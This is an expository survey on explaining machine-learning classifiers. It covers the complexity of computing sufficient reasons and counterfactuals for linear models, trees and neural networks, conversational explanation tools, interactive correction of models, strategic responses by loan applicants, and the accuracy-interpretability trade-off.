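Barceló and colleagues studied binary classifiers with yes-or-no features. Their perceptrons are linear models that predict the positive class when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold, and their multilayer networks use ReLU units. Their decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches can merge, as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

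| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of approved completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Linear models are easy to explain in most of these ways because each feature contributes separately. Suppose an approved applicant is 4 points above the threshold, and changing each of four features would lower the score by 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. A computer can find the fewest changes that lead to a refusal by making the largest reductions first. Losing 3 points leaves the applicant approved, but losing 3 + 2 does not, so two changes are needed. The same order gives the smallest sufficient reason. If the bank fixes the features worth 3 and 2 points, the others can lower the score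 by only 3, which is too little for a refusal. Fixing just one feature is not enough, because the others could still lower the score by 5 or more.

Sorting doesn't help with counting. To find how many of the 16 combinations of these features lead to approval, the computer has to count the sets of losses that add up to 4 or less, of which there are nine. This is a version of the knapsack problem of counting the sets of objects that fit under a weight limit, and it is #P-complete. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can still count quickly by building up a table of totals. For any linear model, it can also efficiently approximate the count as closely as the user likes. Barceló and colleagues show that, on standard assumptions, neither method works for multilayer networks in general.

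A tree makes counting easy because every applicant ends up at exactly one leaf. The bank could write its rule as a tree that approves anyone with a guarantor, then refuses anyone with a low income, and finally checks for a default. Of the four possible applicants with a default, the guarantor leaf covers two, one at each income. The other approving leaf requires a clean record and covers none, so the total is two. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the computer counts the answers the applicant would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite decision, then takes the lowest count.

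Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree. The reason must rule out every leaf with the opposite decision by fixing at least one feature that would have to change to reach that leaf. The loan tree has only two such leaves, and it takes one feature to rule out each. In a tree with a thousand such leaves, each feature might rule out a different few dozen, and no known method always finds the smallest set of features quickly. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies this problem for trees and rule lists, which people might assume are easy to explain because their workings are visible.

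One way around the problem is to start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the rest are still sufficient. For a tree, this quickly gives a reason from which nothing more can be dropped. Dropping the features in a different order might have led to a shorter reason, but many users wouldn't mind.

Multilayer networks are harder because even a small one can encode a difficult puzzle. Suppose a museum wants to put cameras at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a camera at one or both ends. A network takes one feature per junction, which is 1 if the junction has a camera and 0 if it doesn't. For each corridor, a hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b), where a and b are the features for the corridor's two ends. The unit outputs 1 if neither end has a camera and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs "covered" if the units' outputs add up to zero.

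With no cameras, the network outputs "not covered". The smallest change that flips this output is the smallest set of cameras that covers the museum. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete and which Barceló and colleagues use in their proof. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly find the smallest change for every network, even among those with a single hidden layer. Sufficient reasons are even harder to find, because there are exponentially many candidate sets and checking even one is coNP-complete.

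These results prove that some networks are hard to explain, not that all of them are. Every linear model is easy to explain for three of the four questions. The loan rule, for example, can be written as a linear model, a tree or a network. The linear model gives one point for a high income, one for a clean record and two for a guarantor, and it approves anyone with at least two points. A tiny network can express the same rule just as easily, and the explanations are the same in all three forms.

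The comparison with trees applies only to a single tree. Many practical systems use random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) list results showing that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for random forests, as it is for networks. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Being able to read each tree in a forest therefore doesn't make the forest's decisions easy to explain.

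### Shallow and deep networks

The table can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results for networks apply even to those with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which measures how the computation grows with the size of the model and, separately, with k, the number of changes allowed. Treating k separately is reasonable for explanations, since an applicant is unlikely to want a list of fifty changes.

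Some NP-complete problems become manageable when k is small. One algorithm for the museum problem takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the map. With ten cameras and a million corridors, that is about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Theorists believe that the friends problem has no algorithm whose running time depends on the group size only through a separate multiplier, like the 2ᵏ here.

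Barceló and colleagues grade such problems using a hierarchy of classes based on circuits in which each gate outputs the majority vote of its inputs, with higher classes corresponding to deeper circuits. The smallest-change question falls within the tenth class for a network with 6 layers, and is at least as hard as anything in the eleventh for one with 36. If each class really is harder than the one below, the 36-layer networks are harder to explain. The result applies only to networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of units, and it doesn't show that adding a seventh layer to a 6-layer network makes it harder to explain.

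### Explaining the whole model

These questions all concern one applicant, but an auditor may want a global explanation, which changes the ranking. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of features that determines the prediction for every possible input. For the loan rule, this set contains all three features, because each one determines the outcome for at least one applicant. A feature that the rule ignores, such as the applicant's favourite colour, would not be in the set.

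| Smallest sufficient reason | One prediction | All predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Explaining every prediction can be easier than explaining one. A single prediction can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which no feature can be dropped, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one global reason of this kind. It consists of every feature that changes the prediction for at least one input, so a computer can test each feature separately instead of searching through sets of features.

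For linear models, that test is hard. If the weights are whole numbers, a feature worth one point matters only if some combination of the others brings the score to exactly one point below the threshold. Checking whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A local explanation avoids this because the applicant's other feature values are already known. So for an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses gender, a linear model is no easier to check than a network by this measure, while a single tree is easy to check.

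A list of every feature that ever matters is often too long to be useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the requirement, so that fixing the chosen features only has to preserve the prediction with some minimum probability. This makes single predictions harder to explain. The loan rule refuses 3 of the 8 possible applicants, but only 1 of the 4 with high income. Fixing the refused applicant's high income therefore lowers the probability of refusal from 37.5% to 25%. Because fixing another feature can lower the probability, an algorithm that drops features one at a time may stop when it can't drop any single feature, even though it could drop two together.

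Averaging over all applicants removes this difficulty. Across the eight, the average chance that a random completion gets the same decision as the applicant is 53% with nothing fixed and 56% with income fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time always ends with a set from which nothing more can be removed. Finding such a set for a decision tree with independent features takes polynomial time, whereas the same task for a single prediction is NP-hard. If the probabilities come from a fixed set of records, the averaged task takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including networks and forests, but the single-prediction task remains NP-hard for both.

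This helps auditors, but the guarantee covers only the bank's records. It doesn't extend to unusual applicants outside them, and the resulting set isn't necessarily the smallest. It also doesn't help a refused applicant, who wants to know about one decision.

### Worst cases and real models

An NP-hardness proof shows only that no fast algorithm works on every network, unless P equals NP. The networks that banks train may be much easier to explain than the hardest ones. Ignatiev and colleagues used a laptop to explain 3,755 predictions by small neural networks on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. For each prediction, they searched for a set of changes that flips it and from which nothing can be dropped, together with the other features that must stay fixed to guarantee the result. The search took 0.3 seconds on average and never more than 28 seconds.

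But the largest of these networks had 1,121 parameters, while image classifiers often have many millions. For larger networks, accepting a reason longer than the shortest doesn't reliably make the search easier. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that for networks with n features, even finding a reason within a factor of nearly √n of the shortest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For 10,000 pixels, √n is 100. They also note that such limits don't directly apply to the running time of methods that make approximate guesses. They avoid the search by training a network to output a short reason with each prediction, penalizing reasons that are long or insufficient. In their tests, this was much faster than searching after training, and predictive performance was comparable.

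None of these results measures whether a person understands the explanation, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model with 10,000 features by sorting a list, but that reason might contain 4,000 features, which is too many for a clear explanation.

Length was also a problem in the laptop experiments. For the small networks, the median sufficient reason had 15 features, while the median change involved one. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting facts at once. They give the example of a loan approval whose strict sufficient reason has six conditions, including income, debt, citizenship and employment. Income and debt alone might be enough to predict approval with 98% certainty, and would be much easier to remember.

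These shorter explanations are harder to compute. For a single tree, a computer can quickly find a strict reason from which nothing can be dropped, but the same task becomes NP-hard when the reason only has to hold with a chosen probability. For a network, finding the shortest probabilistic reason is NPᴾᴾ-hard, and NPᴾᴾ contains Σ₂ᵖ.

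## What does interaction with users add to the difficulty?

The complexity results above concern a fixed classifier, a fixed input and one precisely stated question. In an interactive application, any of these can change after a person sees an output. A loan officer who hears one explanation may ask a different question, which that explanation may not answer. When someone moves a misfiled email to the right folder, the mail program retrains, and an earlier explanation may go out of date. An explanation may also lead a refused applicant to pay off a debt and apply again with different data. In all these cases, the explanation has to arrive while the person is still waiting for it.

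### Users ask different questions

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, though they often don't say what that alternative is. Miller (2017) calls this alternative the foil in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research from philosophy and psychology. People tend to ask when they expected something different, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018).

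The right answer depends on the foil. The bank described earlier approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has a high income and no past default. It refuses an applicant who has a high income, a past default and no guarantor. If she is comparing this refusal with her successful application two years ago, before the default, the answer is the default. If she is comparing herself with a neighbour who has the same income and default but got a loan, the answer is the neighbour's guarantor. Both answers are true, but each is useless to someone asking the other question.

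*Explainable AI* (2017) argues that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than requests for all the causes, because the explainer only has to understand the difference between two cases. This is clearly right when the user names a particular case for comparison, such as the neighbour. When the user asks only why the result wasn't "approved", a computer first has to find the nearest approved case, which for neural networks is the NP-complete smallest-change problem.

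He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, match six kinds of question to five standard explanation methods. Applied to the refused applicant, their scheme looks roughly like this, with two of the six questions sharing a row:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model decide in general? | Plot of one feature's average effect | With a guarantor, it approves four combinations out of four; without one, it approves one out of four |
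| Why was I refused? | Scores for each feature, or the path through a decision tree | The default and the missing guarantor |
| Why wasn't I approved, and how could I be? | Smallest change | A guarantor or a clean record would have been enough |
| What if my income were low? | Rerun the model | Still refused |
| What could change without affecting the result? | Rerun the model, or the path through a tree | Income |

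A bank that sends every refused applicant a ranked list of features shows them which features mattered most in the decision, but an applicant can't work out from the ranking what she would have to change to be approved.

Even the smallest change that would reverse a decision may be impossible to make, since nobody can erase a past default. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a program that lets users restrict which changes it reports. Users speak or type questions about a decision tree trained on German credit records. Glass-Box answers "Why?" with the shortest change that would reverse the decision. "Why despite?" excludes changes to the features that the user names, and "Why given?" requires the change to include them. The refused applicant could exclude the default and learn that she needs a guarantor. If she repeats the question, Glass-Box lists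 longer and longer alternatives until none remain. She can also ask whether the decision is fair, and the program then looks for a change involving a protected attribute, such as age or gender, that would reverse it.

Sokol and Flach chose a decision tree partly because they could guarantee that the explanations were correct. A tree also makes it easy to search for changes, as expected from the complexity results. They collected feedback at an AI conference and a public festival. The feedback shows that strangers could use the program, but not that it improved their understanding.

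People who use explanation tools at work also say they want to ask follow-up questions. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used methods such as LIME. Of the 26, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, 24 disliked having no indication of how accurate it was, and 23 disliked being unable to ask questions of their own. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method, which is understandable, since only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME and none said they understood those of any other method. The interviewees had mostly only imagined such a system, so their opinions are better evidence of frustration with existing tools than of what would fix it.

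### Does conversation help?

Three of the same researchers helped build such a system, TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A language model translates the user's question into a command like "select patients over 30, raise their body mass index by 10, predict again", written in a small formal language. The program runs the command on the classifier and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. The commands cover 30 of the 31 question types that other researchers had compiled from interviews with product designers.

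Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts and menus that offers similar analyses. Forty-five health-care workers used both to answer questions about a diabetes classifier. Of the questions they completed, they got 92% right with TalkToModel and 66% right with the dashboard. Nearly half of their mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required them to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features.

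The translation step was the weak point. On test questions from three datasets, the best version produced exactly the right command only 64% to 77% of the time. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this step with a newer language model that chooses among functions and can use the earlier conversation, but left the classifier and the explanations unchanged. Thirty lay users then answered 92.1% of questions correctly, compared with 59.0% using the original TalkToModel, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer. Some questions were designed to depend on earlier turns, a known weakness of the old system, so the gap would probably be smaller for simple questions.

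The newer model also writes the replies, so it can get them wrong. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, between 6% and 9% of replies did not faithfully reproduce what the explanation function had returned. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, avoid this by never showing the results to the language model. The model only picks the functions to run, and a template displays their output. An earlier deployment of the same assistant, for models of energy use, recognised what users were asking 94% of the time, according to *Explainability Assistant* (2026).

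Barbu and colleagues compared their chat assistant with a dashboard for a heart disease classifier, using the same explanation methods in both. Only five participants gave valid responses, so the study can show what kinds of mistakes people make but not how often they make them. When asked which feature mattered most for one patient, all five participants using the dashboard named the most important feature for the model as a whole. Using the chat, four of the five named the patient's own top feature. But one participant, asked to describe the model that made the predictions, named the language model that ran the chat. Someone with that misunderstanding might judge the heart disease classifier by how well the chatbot writes.

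Other studies are less encouraging. A study by He and colleagues gave 306 people a loan approval task with explanations from a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or a chat run by a language model, or with no explanations. People who used the language model understood the classifier's features significantly worse than those who used the dashboard or a scripted chat. A later section discusses how far they followed its advice. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a fixed page of questions and answers. The model predicted bike rentals, so it wasn't a classifier, but users similarly had to spot its mistakes. In preliminary results from 42 people, both groups predicted better than the model, and neither outperformed the other.

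One likely reason for the difference is who chose the questions. Slack et al. and Nguyen et al. gave participants questions, and a chat is a quick way to look up answers. In the loan and bike studies, participants had to make a decision and work out for themselves what to ask, and conversation seems to help much less with that. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people who discussed explanations of image classifiers with a chatbot reported understanding them better. These self-reports don't settle the matter, because people may also feel that they understand more after a fluent conversation that taught them little.

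### Corrections change the model

In conventional machine learning, a specialist trains a model, shows it to its future users, collects their comments and trains it again. The model stays the same between these rounds, which may be weeks apart. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen popularised the term "interactive machine learning" in 2003 for a much faster cycle, in which users of an image program corrected its mistakes and the program retrained its model at once. Because such a model changes as people use it, an explanation of it can go out of date in seconds.

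Suppose a mail program sorts messages into hockey and baseball with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the probabilities of a message's words in each folder. It tracks ten words, which together occur 20 times in each folder. "Ice" occurs three times in hockey and never in baseball. The program adds one imaginary occurrence of each word to each folder so that no probability is zero. The probability of "ice" is then (3 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 4/30 in hockey and 1/30 in baseball, and the program can accurately explain that it filed a message under hockey largely because "ice" is four times as likely there.

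The user now corrects one baseball message about a pitcher with ice on his shoulder, which uses the word "ice" three times. The word's probability for baseball rises to (3 + 1)/(23 + 10) = 4/33, almost the same as for hockey. The earlier explanation is now false, although the user did nothing to the message it explained. The user's mental model, the picture of the system they use to predict what it will do, is wrong in the same way. The user may also have meant something different by the correction, such as that messages from this sender are about baseball.

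*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, a program that lets users correct the explanation as well as the label. It displays each word as a pair of bars, one per folder. Dragging a bar upwards adds imaginary occurrences of the word in that folder. If the user raises the number for "ice" in hockey from one to ten, its probability there becomes (3 + 10)/(20 + 19) = 1/3, nearly three times the baseball figure. The program rescales the adjustment as more messages arrive, because otherwise the growing real counts would gradually outweigh it. It also marks every prediction that has just changed, and users can undo any change to the words.

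Kulesza and colleagues tested this on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with five labelled messages about each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. One group could only label messages, while the other also saw the explanations and could add, remove or adjust words. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier put there).

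| Average | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 40 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1, word list used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1, all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People with explanations built better classifiers during the session than people who could only label messages, and each of their actions improved the F1 score about twice as much. But when Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages had better classifiers, because it had supplied almost four times as many labels. Explanatory debugging therefore looks most useful when examples are scarce, such as when someone has just created a folder. The full word list would have been much too long to show as a bar chart, so users could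 not have corrected the more accurate, retrained classifiers this way.

The 52% advantage in understanding needs some qualification. In the test, participants predicted how a new classifier would sort short messages and gave reasons. Only the explanation group received a chart of the classifier's important words, like the one they had used in the session. Most of the difference came from spotting less obvious words, which such a chart makes easy. The other factor in the predictions was the relative size of the folders, on which even the explanation group scored only 1.8 out of 8. The experiment also combined seeing explanations with editing them, so it can't show which of the two helped.

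### Correcting a neural network

A user can adjust the number that naive Bayes assigns to each word. A neural network has no single weight for snow, so a user who notices that the wolf classifier relies on snow can't correct it by lowering one weight.

In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed changing the training instead. A person marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and the network minimises

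ordinary error + λ × Σ (mark × sensitivity)²

The sum runs over all pixels of all training images. The mark is 1 for an irrelevant pixel and 0 otherwise, and the sensitivity is how fast the network's output changes as that pixel changes. λ sets how much the penalty counts. If someone marks the snow as irrelevant, training can reduce the penalty only by making the network less sensitive to the snow, so the network has to use other features to recognise wolves.

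One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey patch added in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test images. A network trained with the patches marked did nearly as well as one trained on clean images.

The penalty only covers sensitivity at the training images. A ReLU network applies different weights in different regions, so its output may be insensitive to snow near every training image and still depend on it elsewhere. The user must also mark everything that carries the unwanted information. If a bank penalises sensitivity to gender but not to a closely correlated feature, the network can use that feature instead.

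In 2019, Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting published a method that works with any classifier. The system picks an image, predicts its label and shows a LIME explanation. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the user points to the part of the image that should not have counted. The system then makes several copies of the image with that part changed and the label kept, and adds them to the training data. For a wolf on snow, it adds copies with the wolf on grass, sand and other backgrounds, until the classifier no longer uses snow to predict "wolf". The method also improved accuracy on images with planted false clues.

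In these accuracy experiments, the corrections came from a simulation that knew which clue was false. Real users may miss the false clue or mark a relevant one as false. They also see only the explanation, so if it is unfaithful, they will correct a fault the classifier doesn't have and leave the real one in place. Each correction changes the classifier, so users then need a new explanation.

### Users change their data

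People also adapt to what they learn about a classifier. Under the toy loan rule from the first section, an applicant with an income of $40,000 and two late payments needs just over $50,000, and one with $30,000 and one late payment needs just over $35,000. If the bank tells them this and they compare letters, they can work out the whole rule, assuming it is a straight line. One more late payment raises the required income by $15,000, so applicants must earn more than $20,000 plus $15,000 for each late payment. Sokol and Flach warn that people could use interactive explanations this way to copy a model or to game it, but they don't measure how often this happens.

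The effect of explaining a decision depends on how applicants respond. Suppose a bank approves 800 people, of whom 5% default, and explains its decision to 200 refused applicants, of whom 20% would default if approved. If these 200 pay off debts and become as reliable as the others, the bank can approve them all and its default rate stays at 5%. If they only make their records look better, for instance by counting a one-off bonus as regular income, and the bank approves them, 40 of them default in addition to the original 40. The default rate among approved borrowers then rises from 5% to 8%, although the classifier has not changed.

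Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. An explanation such as "with $10,000 more you would have been approved" is true of the classifier whether or not the extra income makes repayment more likely. Sokol and Flach make a related point about Glass-Box: users can act on its explanations, but these do not come from a causal model. The bank could keep its rule secret, but then honest applicants wouldn't know what to improve either. If it instead retrains the classifier on the new records, income will probably count for less, and an applicant who spent a year raising her income to the required level may find that the requirement has changed.

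### Answers have to arrive quickly

Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, 21 of whom wanted answers in real time. Some answers are easy to provide that fast. If one run of a classifier takes a millisecond, so does answering a what-if question. Trying every change to one or two of 20 yes-or-no features takes 210 runs, or about a fifth of a second.

Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be revealed, take much longer to compute. In general, an exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the features. At a millisecond per subset, that takes about 17 minutes for 20 features (2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets) and over 12 days for 30.

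The usual remedy is to sample random orders of the 20 features. Sampling 100 orders takes about 1,900 evaluations, or two seconds, but the estimates have random error. Suppose late payments really contribute 5 percentage points to a prediction and income contributes 4, and each contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 100 orders, each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, more than a third of runs will put income first, so an applicant who asks twice may get two different main reasons. Ranking the two correctly about 98% of the time takes 3,200 random orders, or about a minute. The bank could reuse the same random orders every time to make the answer repeatable, but that wouldn't make it more accurate.

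Checking an explanation also takes time. TalkToModel generates five candidate explanations and keeps the one whose top features affect the prediction most when it makes small random changes to them. With its default of 10,000 random changes per test, it must run a classifier with eight features about 200,000 times. At a millisecond each, these runs would take over three minutes if done one at a time, though small models can process many cases at once. The conversation adds further delay. Barbu and colleagues timed two language models. One typically responded in 2 seconds and the other in 3.5, but the slower one once took more than two minutes.

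A bank can also calculate explanations in advance. Exact Shapley values for 10,000 existing applicants would take one computer about four months, or a thousand computers about three hours. The bank can then look up any of them instantly, but they only cover the applicants as they were on the day of the calculation, so an officer can't look up the values for the same applicant with a higher income. And if the classifier retrains after every correction, as EluciDebug does, the bank has to recalculate all 10,000 explanations each time.

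## Does a transparent model have to be less accurate?

A bank could avoid the wait for an explanation by using a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. It could then show each refused applicant the tests that led to the refusal. This would take almost no extra computing, and the explanation would be exact. The usual objection is that the tree would make more mistakes than a neural network, so the bank would turn away more good borrowers and lend to more bad ones.

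A restricted family of models can't fit the training data better than a larger family that contains it, and people often cite this to argue that transparent models must be less accurate. But the restricted family may still predict new cases as well or better. Only experiments can show whether developers lose accuracy in practice when they choose transparent models.

### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

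One family of models contains another if it can compute every function that the other can. For example, neural networks can compute any function that a linear model can, so *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) would call them more expressive than linear models. The best network must fit the training data at least as well as the best linear model, because some network computes the same function as that linear model.

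This argument works only when one family of models contains the other. A tree with three tests can compute the currency rule from earlier, which no weighted sum can, but a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many steps to approximate a sloping straight line. Neither family contains the other, so which one fits better depends on the data.

Even when one family of models contains the other, the larger family can fit the data better just by chance. Suppose that 90% of applicants with high incomes repay, 90% of those with low incomes default, and nothing else about applicants affects repayment. The bank has 24 old loans, one for each combination of income level and birth month. A rule that uses only income gets about 10% of both old and new loans wrong.

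A rule that can also use birth month can make a separate prediction for each combination of income level and birth month, so it fits all 24 old loans. But about one in ten of those loans had an unusual outcome, and the rule predicts that same outcome for every new applicant with the same combination. It is wrong for 90% of applicants in those combinations and 10% in the others, so its overall error rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%.

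*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) divides a model's error on new cases into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best function in the family. The estimation error is the extra error of the function that training picked. Both families in the example have an approximation error of 10%, since no rule can do better than going by income. The larger family adds 8 points of estimation error, which would almost disappear with a hundred old loans for each combination. If birth month did affect repayment, the income rule would have the higher approximation error and might well do worse.

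Learning theory has formal results about estimation error, but judging whether a family of models contains a good function depends mostly on knowledge of the field. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a family that is too simple may underfit, so that even its best function predicts badly. Large neural networks complicate the theory because they often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. The risk of fitting accidental patterns in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a transparent model will be more accurate.

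### The chart and its critics

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of the trade-off in 2001, when he wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Many later papers include a chart of the same idea, with linear models and trees at the interpretable end and neural networks at the accurate end. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* explicitly presents its chart as tentative and adds that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate.

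Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, criticized the chart in a 2019 paper that urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons was that explanations of black boxes are often unfaithful, which the next section discusses. Another was that the trade-off is largely a myth for data with meaningful features. She objected that such charts are often not based on measurements and may compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a recent neural network.

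Rudin's main example was COMPAS, which uses a secret formula to score the risk of reoffending. A list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predicts rearrest about as accurately. Rudin also argued that developers keep revising a model after first training it. Those who can read their model notice mistakes in the data and fix them, so the final version may be more accurate than a black box whose mistakes nobody found.

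Rudin denies that the trade-off is necessary, but doesn't deny that it sometimes occurs. A single task on which a readable model is as accurate as any other is enough to refute the claim that the trade-off always occurs. But a bank choosing a model for its loans needs to know how often readable models do this well. The best theoretical reason to expect that they often do comes from the same paper by Breiman.

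### When many models are about equally good

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, and saw it as a problem for anyone who interprets a model to learn about the world. The two SVMs that Dhar and Cherkassky trained illustrate this problem, since they had the same error but produced different trees.

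*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, argues that the effect is a reason for optimism about finding models that are both simple and accurate. The Rashomon set contains all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If this set is large, it is reasonable to expect some of its models to be simple.

For example, suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off. The best cut-off is $41,370, but anything from $38,000 to $44,000 does nearly as well. Call a cut-off simple if it is a multiple of $5,000. The range of good cut-offs is $6,000 wide, so it must contain a simple one, which here is $40,000. If only the cut-offs from $41,000 to $42,000 had been good, the range would have been too narrow to guarantee a simple one, and in fact it would not have contained one.

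In the general version, functions replace cut-offs, and the distance between two functions measures how much their outputs differ. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) assumes that every function in a complex family has a simple function within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, meaning every function within δ of some central one, it must contain a simple function near the centre. If it contains several such balls, with centres at least 2δ apart, it contains at least as many simple functions as balls.

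The argument therefore works only if the Rashomon set is large and the simple family comes close to every function in the complex family. Straight-line rules, for example, don't come close to the currency rule. A simple function can also be unreadable. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), a later essay by Rudin, gives lower-degree polynomials as an example of simpler functions, but a degree-two polynomial in the 784 pixels of a digit image can have about 308,000 terms.

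The essay also explains how large Rashomon sets arise. When outcomes are noisy, complex models fit the noise and do badly on new cases, so developers move to a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. Loans are a plausible case, because illness or divorce can ruin a borrower whose application looked perfect. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker when there is little noise. Recognising a cat in a clear photograph involves little noise, and neural networks have their biggest advantage on this kind of task.

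A bank can't list every model in a Rashomon set, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the set is probably large if many different algorithms are about equally accurate. This is easy to test, but if one of those algorithms produces transparent models, the bank already has an accurate transparent model and doesn't need the theory. The theory is most useful when the transparent models a bank has tried are slightly less accurate than the others, because it gives the bank a reason to keep looking for a better one.

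### Evidence from tabular data

Most comparisons use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. The strongest transparent competitor is usually a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. A GAM for loans might have a curve for income that rises steeply up to $60,000 and then flattens, and another for late payments. Users can plot the curves and read off each feature's effect. A basic GAM can't compute the currency rule because it has no interactions between features, though some newer versions add them for a few pairs.

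*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tried both a generalised additive model (GAM) and a neural network on the same real data. The papers reported that the neural network was better on 27% of the 430 datasets, that the GAM was better on 19%, and that the two were equivalent on 9%. Most of the rest had no clear verdict, often because the paper was about some other model. The reported scores did not consistently favour either side. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features, but this advantage shrank over the years.

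These networks were mostly tiny. Only about a third of the datasets came with enough detail to count the network's parameters, and the median count was 21, excluding the input layer. The median dataset had seven features and 1,400 cases. The review is good evidence that a GAM can match a small network on a small table, but weak evidence about larger ones. Also, about two thirds of the tasks were regression, the prediction of a number, rather than classification.

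*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning them over 68,500 training runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for such data. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on particular datasets.

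*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is broader, with 16 transparent methods and 216 datasets, but it mainly compares transparent methods with one another. Among the classifiers, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would do best, so a bank has to try several. Methods that search for especially sparse models also took much longer to train, an "interpretability tax" in the paper's terms. The Rashomon argument does not address training time, because it shows that a simple model exists without giving a quick way to find it.

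Transparent models are sometimes clearly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which random forests were more accurate than the main transparent method by an average of just under 5%. The paper calls this gap modest, but for a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a gap of five percentage points would mean 5,000 more wrong decisions.

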